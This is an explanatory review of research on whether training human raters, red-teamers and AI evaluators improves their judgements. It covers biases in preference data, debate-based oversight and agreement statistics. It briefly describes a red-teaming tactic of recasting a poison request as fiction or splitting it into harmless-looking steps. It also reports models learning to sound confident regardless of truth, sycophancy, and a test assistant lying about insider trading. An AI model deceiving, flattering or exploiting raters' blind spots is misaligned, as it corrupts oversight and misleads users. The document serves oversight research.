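# Does training human red-teamers, annotators and AI evaluators work? Testing trained raters against untrained ones

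## Who judges AI systems, and why would they need training?

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce. Most of these systems are now large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. No one has written a complete set of rules for what makes an answer good, so developers collect people's judgements of particular answers. Some of these raters first take a course, practise on sample cases or get feedback on their early work, while others start after reading a page of instructions. Developers who pay for training assume that it removes known biases and makes judgements more accurate and consistent. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades on people who rate employees or examine medical students, but few researchers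 have tested it on people who judge AI.

### The annotator, the red-teamer and the AI evaluator

An annotator labels data or compares AI outputs, often to produce training data. In a typical task, the annotator reads a conversation with a chatbot and picks the better of two possible replies. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave raters 800 such items and scored each choice against the preference of the person who had the original conversation.

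A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail so that developers can find and fix the fault. Suppose a chatbot is meant to refuse to help make a poison. The red-teamer might ask outright, get a refusal, then present the same request as a scene in a novel or split it into steps that each look harmless. This work takes judgement as well as ingenuity, because the red-teamer must decide whether a reply contains dangerous information or only sounds as if it does. Developers can add successful attacks to the training data and count them when deciding whether a system is ready for release.

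An AI evaluator judges whether a system or its output is correct, safe or fit for use, and an auditor does so formally. In the study by Shi and colleagues, some raters read an AI agent's plan and judged whether it was safe. An agent is a system that acts rather than only answering. Working without AI help, committees of three caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans that the study presented in detail and passed the rest.

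In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) find human judgement at every stage of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. People select the data, state the preferences a model learns from, audit the finished system and monitor it while it is in use.

Shi and colleagues recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online service that finds study participants, and gave them task descriptions and instructions but no training. Across 3,957 items, which ranged from fact-checking to spotting deception, unassisted committees of three answered 62.5% correctly. Claude Sonnet, an AI model, answered 65.3% correctly. Neither figure describes everyday rating work, because the researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes and removed items that a screening model found too easy. Without a trained group for comparison,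 the study also doesn't show how many of the errors training could have prevented.

### How ratings train a model

Preference ratings reach the model in steps. Raters first compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a second model, known as a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r* and so predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. A common formula makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

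P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 88% when they differ by 2. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. At this stage the reward model replaces the raters, and it scores many answers that no person has seen.

We can treat a rater's impression of an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias that all raters share, and an error specific to that rater on that day. If the individual errors are independent, averaging over 100 raters shrinks them to a tenth of their typical size but leaves the shared bias unchanged. So if most raters give extra credit for a confident tone, the reward model will too, and the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. The individual errors only partly cancel in practice, because developers seldom have 100 ratings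 of the same pair of answers and rely on the reward model to average over many different pairs. Rare kinds of question may have too few ratings for that to work.

Hiring more raters and taking a majority vote does not reliably correct their errors. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a majority vote strengthens weakly good judgement and makes weakly bad judgement worse. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a committee of three is right about 65% of the time and a committee of 101 about 98%. But if a shared bias leaves each rater right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, and their errors are otherwise independent, a committee of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

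Human error is one reason for the interest in changing how people judge AI systems. Shi and colleagues warn that errors people make under time pressure end up in the trained system, which is then rewarded for behaviour that looks good without being good. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, likewise trace systematic errors in oversight to the biases of human evaluators. Even when an evaluator's mistake doesn't affect a model's training, it can allow a faulty system to be released to the public.

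### Knowledge, experience and training in judging

"Expertise" can mean subject knowledge, experience or training in judging. If a chatbot answers questions about heart disease, a cardiologist has knowledge of the subject, and someone who has rated chatbot answers full time for two years has experience. A student who has spent an afternoon learning the rating criteria, scoring practice cases and getting feedback on their mistakes has training in judging. The cardiologist may never have used a rating scale, and the full-time rater may have repeated one mistake for two years because nobody pointed it out.

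A naive rater judges items after reading only the basic task instructions. A trained rater has completed a defined course of instruction, practice or feedback for the task. An expert rater has long experience or professional knowledge of the field, whether or not anyone has trained them to rate. By these definitions, the participants in the study by Shi and colleagues were naive raters, although they came from a pool that Prolific keeps for AI tasks and some had presumably done similar work before. The distinction between expert and trained raters matters because a study in which cardiologists outscore members of the public doesn't show what a course in rating would do for either group.

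Irving and Askell also distinguish knowledge from the ability to judge. They point to evidence that professional political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, and that expertise often does not transfer between fields. They suggest, as a possibility to test, that skill in weighing arguments might transfer where knowledge does not.

### Can people learn to be good judges?

Irving and Askell wrote their paper at OpenAI to encourage social scientists to work on AI safety. It centers on a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks the winner, and developers train the systems to win. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy, because a judge can often follow an argument or check a fact that they couldn't have found alone.

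Irving and Askell expect debate to expose and correct biases when the judge is strong, but a judge who accepts any argument that confirms a prejudice will train the debaters to supply such arguments. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, though they admit this is only intuition. They also did not know whether most people fall above or below that threshold.

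They therefore asked how well randomly chosen, untrained people judge. They also asked whether anyone can tell good judges from bad. One could compare a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or recognised experts, but any of these filters could add its own bias. Their third question was whether the ability to judge well generalises across domains. If it doesn't, a judge's good record on questions with known answers gives little reason to trust their verdicts on questions without known answers. Finally, they asked whether training improves judges, and listed peer review, practice, debiasing (teaching people about a cognitive bias and how to counter it), argument mapping and tournaments among the methods worth trying.

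Irving and Askell based their optimism on research into forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept their lead for years. These "superforecasters" succeeded by using particular methods and habits of thought, and they improved with careful practice and when they worked in teams. Even ordinary forecasters improved after brief training in probability. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges", people who judge well enough that AI systems trained to persuade them would end up telling the truth.

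The analogy with forecasting is weaker in two places. First, forecasters eventually learn what happened, whereas debate is meant for questions that nobody can settle by other means. Irving and Askell recognise this problem and propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Second, an AI system that developers train against a particular judge will adapt to that judge's blind spots, which world events do not do to a forecaster. A course that helps people see through today's bad arguments may therefore help less against arguments optimised to fool the people who took it. Any fair test needs skilled liars, and Irving and Askell worried that human debaters might lie badly from lack of practice or inclination, which would make the judges look better than they are.

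Irving and Askell noted that developers have a practical advantage over psychologists who study everyday behaviour and want to leave it undisturbed. Developers can train their judges and drop those who still perform badly. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgements.

### Systematic human error on the research agenda

By October 2025, when he gave the keynote that appears in *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The institute has taken up much of the 2019 programme. In the part of its *Cognitive Science* agenda on systematic human error, AISI lists what may distort the human preferences that developers use as a training signal: idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind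 spots. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle establish, and that the model has more information about the task than its raters do. For instance, a rater reading code may be unable to tell whether it will run.

AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, or arranging the rules so that imperfect judges still produce a good result. Its agenda credits Irving and Askell with inspiring its eight example problems. Several concern how to combine judgements, for example by giving more weight to confident raters or letting raters talk before they decide. Others concern help from AI systems. Little about training remains in the list, and the closest problem is whether people can learn how much time a given choice deserves.

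Other researchers assume they will have trained people. In the oversight proposal *Human-AI Complementarity*, "carefully selected and trained humans" deliberate over the principles that an AI system should follow.

UK AISI's alignment team has looked for ways to tolerate human error. The team assumes that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, rather than that their mistakes are random, and wants debates to report uncertainty whenever errors on that scale could reverse the answer. A reader of the follow-up post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asked how anyone could measure this fraction by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Trainers have the same problem, because without known answers they cannot show that a course has made people more accurate, and they may not know what to teach. *Automated alignment is harder than you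 think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong. Breaking such a task into smaller parts is only a partial solution, since experts will probably disagree about some of the parts too.

Voudouris and colleagues, whose co-authors include Irving, sort the difficulties of human supervision into five bottlenecks:

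- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
- too little attention and time for the amount of material to be judged
- weak counterfactual reasoning, that is, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- checking that fails because the rater knows too little about the subject

Biased judgement is the clearest target for training. Training might also teach raters where to direct their attention, though it cannot give them more time. A rater who cannot follow a mathematical proof needs to learn mathematics or get help, which a short course in judging does not provide. Where raters' values differ, training them all to one standard could even do harm, because it may hide disagreement that developers ought to know about.

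The evidence on bias also comes mainly from other kinds of judgement. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from the same year, Voudouris and four co-authors argue that biases known from psychology, such as the pull of an irrelevant first number on a later estimate, contaminate the feedback that trains AI systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied the psychological work on bias to judgements of open-ended language.

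### What a training course can claim to do

Designers of a rater training course can claim that it reduces the bias it is meant to correct, raises accuracy, or raises agreement. Accuracy is how closely raters' judgements match the reference labels, the answers counted as correct for scoring. Agreement is how closely raters' judgements match one another, whether or not they are correct. Training can improve any one of these without improving the others.

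Training can make a rater more suspicious without making them any better at telling good answers from bad. For example, a rater might judge 100 confidently worded answers, of which 50 are correct. Before training, the rater accepts 45 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. That makes 60 right verdicts, because the rater also rejects 15 wrong answers. After a course that warns against trusting a confident tone, the rater accepts 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Total acceptances have fallen from 80 to 50, which matches the number of correct answers, but the rater still gets only 60 verdicts right. Conversely, practice in checking facts may raise accuracy while the rater still favours the confident answer in every doubtful case.

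Training can make raters agree more without making them more accurate. If a course teaches raters that answers with references are reliable, they will agree more often, but they will all accept the same false answers that have references. Accuracy can also rise while agreement falls. Suppose two raters misjudge the same 40 items out of 100, so that they agree on all 100. After training, each misjudges only 20, and none of their errors overlap. Each rater's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, but their agreement has fallen from 100% to 60%. A developer who tracked only agreement would probably cancel the course, even though it halved each rater's errors.

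## What do untrained raters get wrong about AI output?

A training course is worth paying for only if raters make mistakes that it can correct. Researchers look for these mistakes by changing one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and checking whether raters' verdicts change, or by comparing the verdicts with reference labels. Most of the raters in these studies had read instructions but had not taken a training course, though some had practiced a little first.

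### Confident wording hides factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice in it. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use technical language or words a child would know. Crowdworkers from Prolific then marked the errors in each answer, using written definitions of each error type. Other crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. The experiment covered 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks.

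Changing a model's tone can also change how many errors it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type and used their own verdicts as reference labels. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' ordinary style, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

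Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way. Crowdworkers reported about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Crowdworkers did judge both complex and assertive answers to be less repetitive than they were.

Assertive answers also got higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Good answers may sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone raised the marks. In an earlier experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared quality marks from one group of crowdworkers with error reports from another. Refusing to answer lowered the marks most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A developer who collects only an overall mark may therefore miss a model's factual errors.

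These results come from 2023 models, and the people who designed the experiment also supplied the reference labels. The gap could be larger or smaller with current models and independent experts.

### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Raters may also reward answers for their form. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these. For instance, one answer might say that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other might say the same in medical terms. For each feature, the study collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and used the majority choice.

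Human raters favoured the five features less than the models used in their place did. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for humans, a slight tendency to avoid the feature, and +0.36 for a reward model. Human raters chose flattering answers about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose them roughly 75–85% of the time. Lists were an exception. Reward models strongly favoured them and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs, so people must usually have chosen the lists too.

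Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Neither figure establishes a bias, because the answer with the list may have been clearer or more complete. The data also come from several collections, so the percentages aren't specific to untrained raters.

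A slight human preference can still matter if a reward model exaggerates it. Developers can correct some of this exaggeration without training raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled worse. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Raters may favour agreement with a user's opinions even if they don't favour flattery. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*. They found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). The flattery experiment doesn't contradict this. Its flattering answers praised opinions the researchers had written into the questions, such as the view that modern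 art is lazy, which raters may not have shared. People may find it harder to mark down an answer that agrees with their own beliefs.

### Judging an answer after seeing the model's verdict

Evaluators often know a model's conclusion before they check it. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects people who don't know the subject. They wrote or adapted two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and the raters knew that it was usually but not always right.

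In a preliminary experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each, once as a first guess and again after questioning the model in a chat. Half of them also read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read the model's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. Some also received six research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the research without an AI answer.

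| What people had | Who they were | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A chat with the model | Prolific raters | 69% |
| The chat, plus arguments for both answers | Prolific raters | 73% |
| The model's answer and online research | Freelancers | 74% |
| The same, plus research questions from the model | Freelancers | 73% |
| Online research only | Ten people without AI | 73% |
| The model's answers alone | No human judge | 75% |

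None of these groups did better than someone who accepted every answer the model gave. The model helped the Prolific raters, who had started at 55%, barely above chance, but most of them could not tell when it was wrong. The Prolific raters were also not strictly naive, since they had spent a median of 18 minutes on a tutorial that suggested ways to question the model, such as asking for particular facts before asking for an answer. The freelancers had completed a small version of their task before joining.

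The overall scores don't show that Prolific raters who read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, and moved less towards the model's answer after the chat. Recchia and colleagues found this advantage in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, so it needs to be replicated. Some raters also found the model's errors by themselves. Of 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong and the rater ended up right, 40 succeeded because the rater drew out contradictions, combined information from different questions, or both. In another 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer.

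The research questions gave the freelancers no such advantage. In the first wave of recruits, people who received the questions did slightly worse (72%) than those who did not (74%). The difference disappeared in a second wave, in which people earned $15 for each correct answer. Subject experts thought that only 39% of the research questions written for the model's wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

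Online research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Several freelancers explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, however. Suppose that research exposes a wrong answer with probability *d* and never casts doubt on a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, then after a search that finds nothing wrong, the chance that its answer is right is:

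0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − *d*))

A rater who starts out 75% confident in the model's verdict, and who would find one error in five, should be about 79% confident after searching and finding none. A rater who could not recognise an error should stay at 75%, no matter how long they search. The freelancers may have favoured evidence for the model, overestimated their ability to find errors, or both. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask some people to research a question and commit to an answer before seeing the model's verdict.

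Earlier research had been more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns by the human, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations, so the extra turns may not have caused the wrong answers. But the pattern fits a strategy in which people answer what they know and trust the model on the rest. That strategy no longer improves on the model alone once the model can answer every question the rater can.

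### When AI help spreads the model's mistakes

The 2026 study by Shi and colleagues covers more kinds of work and includes 35,613 judgements from untrained raters. Claude Sonnet and unassisted committees of three scored similarly overall but often went wrong on different items. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

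People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. One task asked whether an AI assistant had lied about insider trading. Sonnet wrongly accused the assistant in 31 cases that the committees judged correctly, while the reverse happened only twice. But Sonnet caught four lies that the committees missed. When judging simple plans for a household robot, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, but also refused 15 safe ones that Sonnet accepted. The committees were cautious about robots but reluctant to call an assistant a liar, so telling them to "be more suspicious" would not have suited both tasks.

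Shi and colleagues then tried two forms of AI help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini, a model from Google, split the task into smaller questions and suggested answers to many of them. The committees' overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. It barely changed because the help raised accuracy on items the models got right and lowered it on items they got wrong. On items Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's list. On items Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with Gemini's smaller questions.

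In one example, a user asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched and the other ended with a general summary. The user preferred the reply that mentioned the film, as did all three unassisted raters. Sonnet commented that the question about the film was out of place, and all three raters who saw its comments chose the other reply. No rater could see the earlier conversation, where the film had presumably come up.

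Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies on Prolific, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the fall. Some results also come from few people, such as the robot plans, which only 11 unassisted raters judged.

### Tired or distressed raters

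Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could bias many raters in the same direction by affecting their mood, attention and ability to regulate their emotions. If workers at one company spend their mornings labelling violent material and their afternoons comparing chatbot replies, many of them might prefer replies that offer immediate comfort.

Suppose rested raters choose the comforting reply 50% of the time and distressed raters choose it 70% of the time. If distressed raters supply 40% of the labels, the comforting reply wins 58% of all comparisons. As with any shared bias, collecting more labels under the same conditions would not bring the figure back to 50%.

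Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that psychological strain changes raters' preferences, but they do not base this on measurements of such changes. They set out five testable predictions, a pilot study and a plan for an audit. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, with less direct evidence from people who compare chatbot answers. Developers could test the hypothesis by recording hours, breaks and previous tasks alongside each label, since available datasets usually lack these details.

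### Which of these errors could training change?

These errors have at least four causes: lack of knowledge, lack of attention, a misunderstood standard and cognitive bias. A single error can have several causes. A rater who passes a false claim about a drug may not know any pharmacology, may have skimmed the answer, may think only the quality of the writing counts, or may have trusted the answer's confident tone. Trainers can find out which causes apply by changing one thing at a time: supplying the missing fact, allowing more time, explaining the standard again or rewriting the answer in a neutral tone.

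**Lack of knowledge.** Unassisted committees in the study by Shi and colleagues scored 37.9% on 58 test questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, while Sonnet scored 84.5%. The researchers built these questions from legislation and medical sources, which few members of the public know. Across the full set of such questions, both forms of AI help raised committee accuracy by more than 30 points, so the raters probably lacked information. A short course cannot supply that information, but it might teach raters to recognise questions they should pass to a lawyer. This would also have helped the freelancers who grew more confident after a fruitless search.

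Carelessness seems to explain few of the errors that Hosking and colleagues found. They included some answers that a model had written for an unrelated request, and crowdworkers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Checking facts takes more effort than spotting an irrelevant answer, and crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals. Training could show raters which claims to check first. Tired raters need shorter shifts, and a course that adds an hour to their working day could make them more tired. More motivation may not be enough either. Recchia and colleagues told half of their Prolific raters about a £6 bonus for good questioning and found no effect on accuracy.

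**A misunderstood standard.** Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the answers to the wrong request. The instructions had told them to judge facts in absolute terms, so a true statement should have counted as true even when it answered the wrong question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other verdicts, which would be a cognitive bias. Some crowdworkers may also not have understood the difference between "untrue" and "irrelevant". In either case, the researchers expect precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators to reduce the problem in part. Of the four causes, this one looks the easiest for a course to correct, because the trainer knows the standard and can show raters where they departed from it.

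Some apparent rater errors come from the task or the software. When committees in the study by Shi and colleagues tried to predict which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, they matched the user's choice on 46.1% of the test items, no better than chance. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, and training could not have told them what it contained. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses because people had typed "1. TRUE" or something similar where the software required a colon. A developer who blamed the raters for those losses might have paid for training instead of fixing the software.

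A course on cognitive bias would target raters' tendency to trust a confident tone and to be swayed by the model's verdict. Trainers could show raters false answers written confidently and true ones written hesitantly, then tell them which they had misjudged. Practice with both kinds should keep raters from simply becoming more suspicious.

Developers can also change the task instead of training raters. They can present arguments for both answers, or ask for the rater's verdict before revealing the model's, a method Shi and colleagues propose testing. A course that takes several hours should therefore have to outperform these quicker changes as well as no training.

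## How are accuracy, bias and consistency measured?

To test whether a course improved raters' judgement, researchers must first turn the raters' verdicts into scores. Most methods come from psychology, educational testing and medicine. The calculations work equally well for ratings of AI output, although some of their assumptions are harder to meet.

### Percentage correct and signal detection

Percentage correct is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. It counts a missed flaw and a false alarm as equally bad, and it depends on how many of the test answers are flawed. If only one answer in ten is flawed, a rater who passes everything scores 90%.

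Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones from their general readiness to call answers flawed. The calculation starts with two shares: H is the share of flawed answers that the rater flags, and F is the share of sound answers that the rater flags by mistake. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

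d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose each answer gives the rater an impression of how faulty it is. The impressions from flawed answers form one bell curve, those from sound answers form another, and the rater flags any answer beyond a cut-off. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two peaks. Response bias (c) is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks, and a negative value means the rater leans towards calling answers flawed.

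Here is an invented comparison of naive and trained raters:

| | Naive raters | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged (H) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sound answers flagged (F) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| z(H) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | 0.305 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.57 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are flawed | 60% | 59% |
| Accuracy if one in ten is flawed | 60% | 42% |
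| Accuracy if nine in ten are flawed | 60% | 76% |

The trained raters catch more flaws only because they flag more of everything. Out of 100 answers, half of them flawed, they catch 40 flaws instead of 30, but they also wrongly flag 31 sound answers instead of 20. Reporting only that the course raised the share of flaws caught from 60% to 80% would therefore be accurate but misleading. The gain of 0.03 in d′ is far too small to take seriously, because chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.26 if one rater of each kind judged 100 flawed and 100 sound answers.

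A developer may still want the extra caution, since missing a dangerous reply can do more harm than flagging a harmless one. But telling raters "if in doubt, flag it" might make them just as cautious without a course.

For AI judges, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy, a score that doesn't change with the mix of flawed and sound answers. It is the average of the share of flawed answers flagged and the share of sound answers passed, or ½[H + (1 − F)]. The naive raters score 60% and the trained ones 59%. A related statistic, Youden's J, is H − F.

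Even balanced accuracy can stay the same when discrimination changes. The rater from the first section got 60 of 100 confidently worded answers right both before and after a course. Before the course, the rater flagged 15 of the 50 wrong answers and 5 of the 50 correct ones, so d′ was 0.76. Afterwards, the rater flagged 30 wrong answers and 20 correct ones, so d′ was 0.51. The course removed a strong tendency to accept answers but also made the rater worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. If it had only removed that tendency, the rater would have got about 65 right.

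These calculations assume that a rater's impressions form two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. They also fail when a rater flags all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count. A single d′ can't show that a rater spots every arithmetic mistake but no false citations, so a researcher may need to calculate it separately for each type of flaw.

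### Scoring stated confidence

Some raters give a probability instead of a plain verdict. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the statement turned out true and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A rater who is 80% sure that an answer is correct scores 0.04 if it is and 0.64 if it isn't. A rater who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

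The Brier score combines discrimination (telling right answers from wrong ones) with calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues checked a model that was right 75% of the time. Someone who put 75% on every answer would score 0.19 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a fruitless search raised that person's confidence to 95% on every answer, the score would worsen to 0.23. A course could therefore improve Brier scores just by teaching people to be less confident. Researchers can check for this by grouping judgements by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

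### Agreement between raters

Researchers can measure agreement without reference labels. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell, Morawietz and colleagues (2016) repeat an old objection that this measure favours scales with few categories. Two people who choose at random will agree half the time when there are two options, but only a fifth of the time with five.

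Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compares AI judges with human annotators, gives the formula as:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each rater used each category as often as they do now but assigned verdicts at random. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding up the products gives P_e.

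Suppose two raters agree on 90 answers out of 100. If each flags half the answers, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each flags only ten answers, P_e is 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44, although they agree just as often. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) describes this "kappa paradox" and warns that kappa values from different studies are not comparable. The same problem can arise when comparing two groups in one experiment. If a course makes raters flag more answers, kappa may change even though their percentage agreement stays the same. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.88 in the second case. Because the two statistics can differ this much on the same ratings, a researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

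Ratings of AI output show a similar effect. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries for OpenAI. On a seven-point scale for factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.50. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappa to the large number of top scores.

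Annotation projects often use Krippendorff's alpha, because it works with any number of raters and with items that some of them skipped:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between pairs of ratings, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* explains that alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. If a five-point scale is treated as numerical, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. But Geijer and colleagues point out that alpha doesn't distinguish a consistent difference between raters from random scatter. If alpha is low, the trainer still has to find out whether one rater is harsh or all the raters are erratic.

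For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_error)

V_raters is the variation from some raters being harsher than others, and V_error is the remaining variation. With values of 4, 2 and 2, the ICC is 0.50. If only the ranking of answers matters, the researcher can leave out V_raters, which gives 0.67. If four raters score each answer and the developer uses their average, V_raters and V_error shrink to a quarter and the ICC is 0.80. All three figures describe the same raters, so Geijer and colleagues insist that researchers report which version they used. A paper that reported 0.80 for the average of four trained raters and 0.50 for single untrained raters would not have shown any effect of training, because averaging alone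 could explain the difference.

The ICC also depends on which answers are scored. If the same raters scored answers that were closer in quality, so that V_answers was 1 instead of 4, the first figure would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. Trained and naive raters should therefore score the same answers.

None of these measures can detect a mistake that raters share, such as too much trust in references. For example, two raters might judge 100 answers by passing every answer that cites references and flagging the rest. If 30 of the 50 answers with references are sound and 30 of the 50 without them are flawed, each rater is right 60% of the time. But the raters agree on every answer, so kappa is 1.

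Suppose a third rater is right on 80 of the 100 answers and makes errors unrelated to references. This rater agrees with each of the others on only about 56 answers, so a manager who kept the raters with the highest agreement would dismiss the best one. Low agreement is common among people trying to spot AI-written text. When each item has a single right answer, it proves that some verdicts are wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of error when raters can reasonably disagree.

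### Cronbach's four components of accuracy

A person can be accurate for several reasons. In an example from *Chapter 12. Accuracy*, Roberto correctly predicts a warm and sunny day. He may be optimistic about everything or only about the weather, or he may have used good meteorological tools. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, found the same ambiguity in studies that asked people to predict how others would describe themselves on a questionnaire. He showed that the usual accuracy score was a sum of four separate errors and that researchers had drawn psychological conclusions from what might be mathematical side effects.

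Cronbach's method applies whenever people rate several things on several dimensions. Suppose answer A is well written but mostly false, with reference scores of 2 for facts and 6 for clarity, and answer B has reference scores of 6 for both. A rater gives A 5 for facts and 7 for clarity, and gives B 6 for both. In the table, *y* is the rater's score and *x* is the reference score for answer *o* on dimension *i*. A bar marks an average over all scores, unless a letter limits it to one answer or one dimension. The formulas in the table divide Cronbach's sums by the number of dimensions, so each gives an average squared error.

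| Component | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The rater's overall average with the reference average | (ȳ − x̄)² | 1.00 |
| Differential elevation | How far each answer's average lies above or below the overall average | Mean over answers of [(ȳ_o − ȳ) − (x̄_o − x̄)]² | 1.00 |
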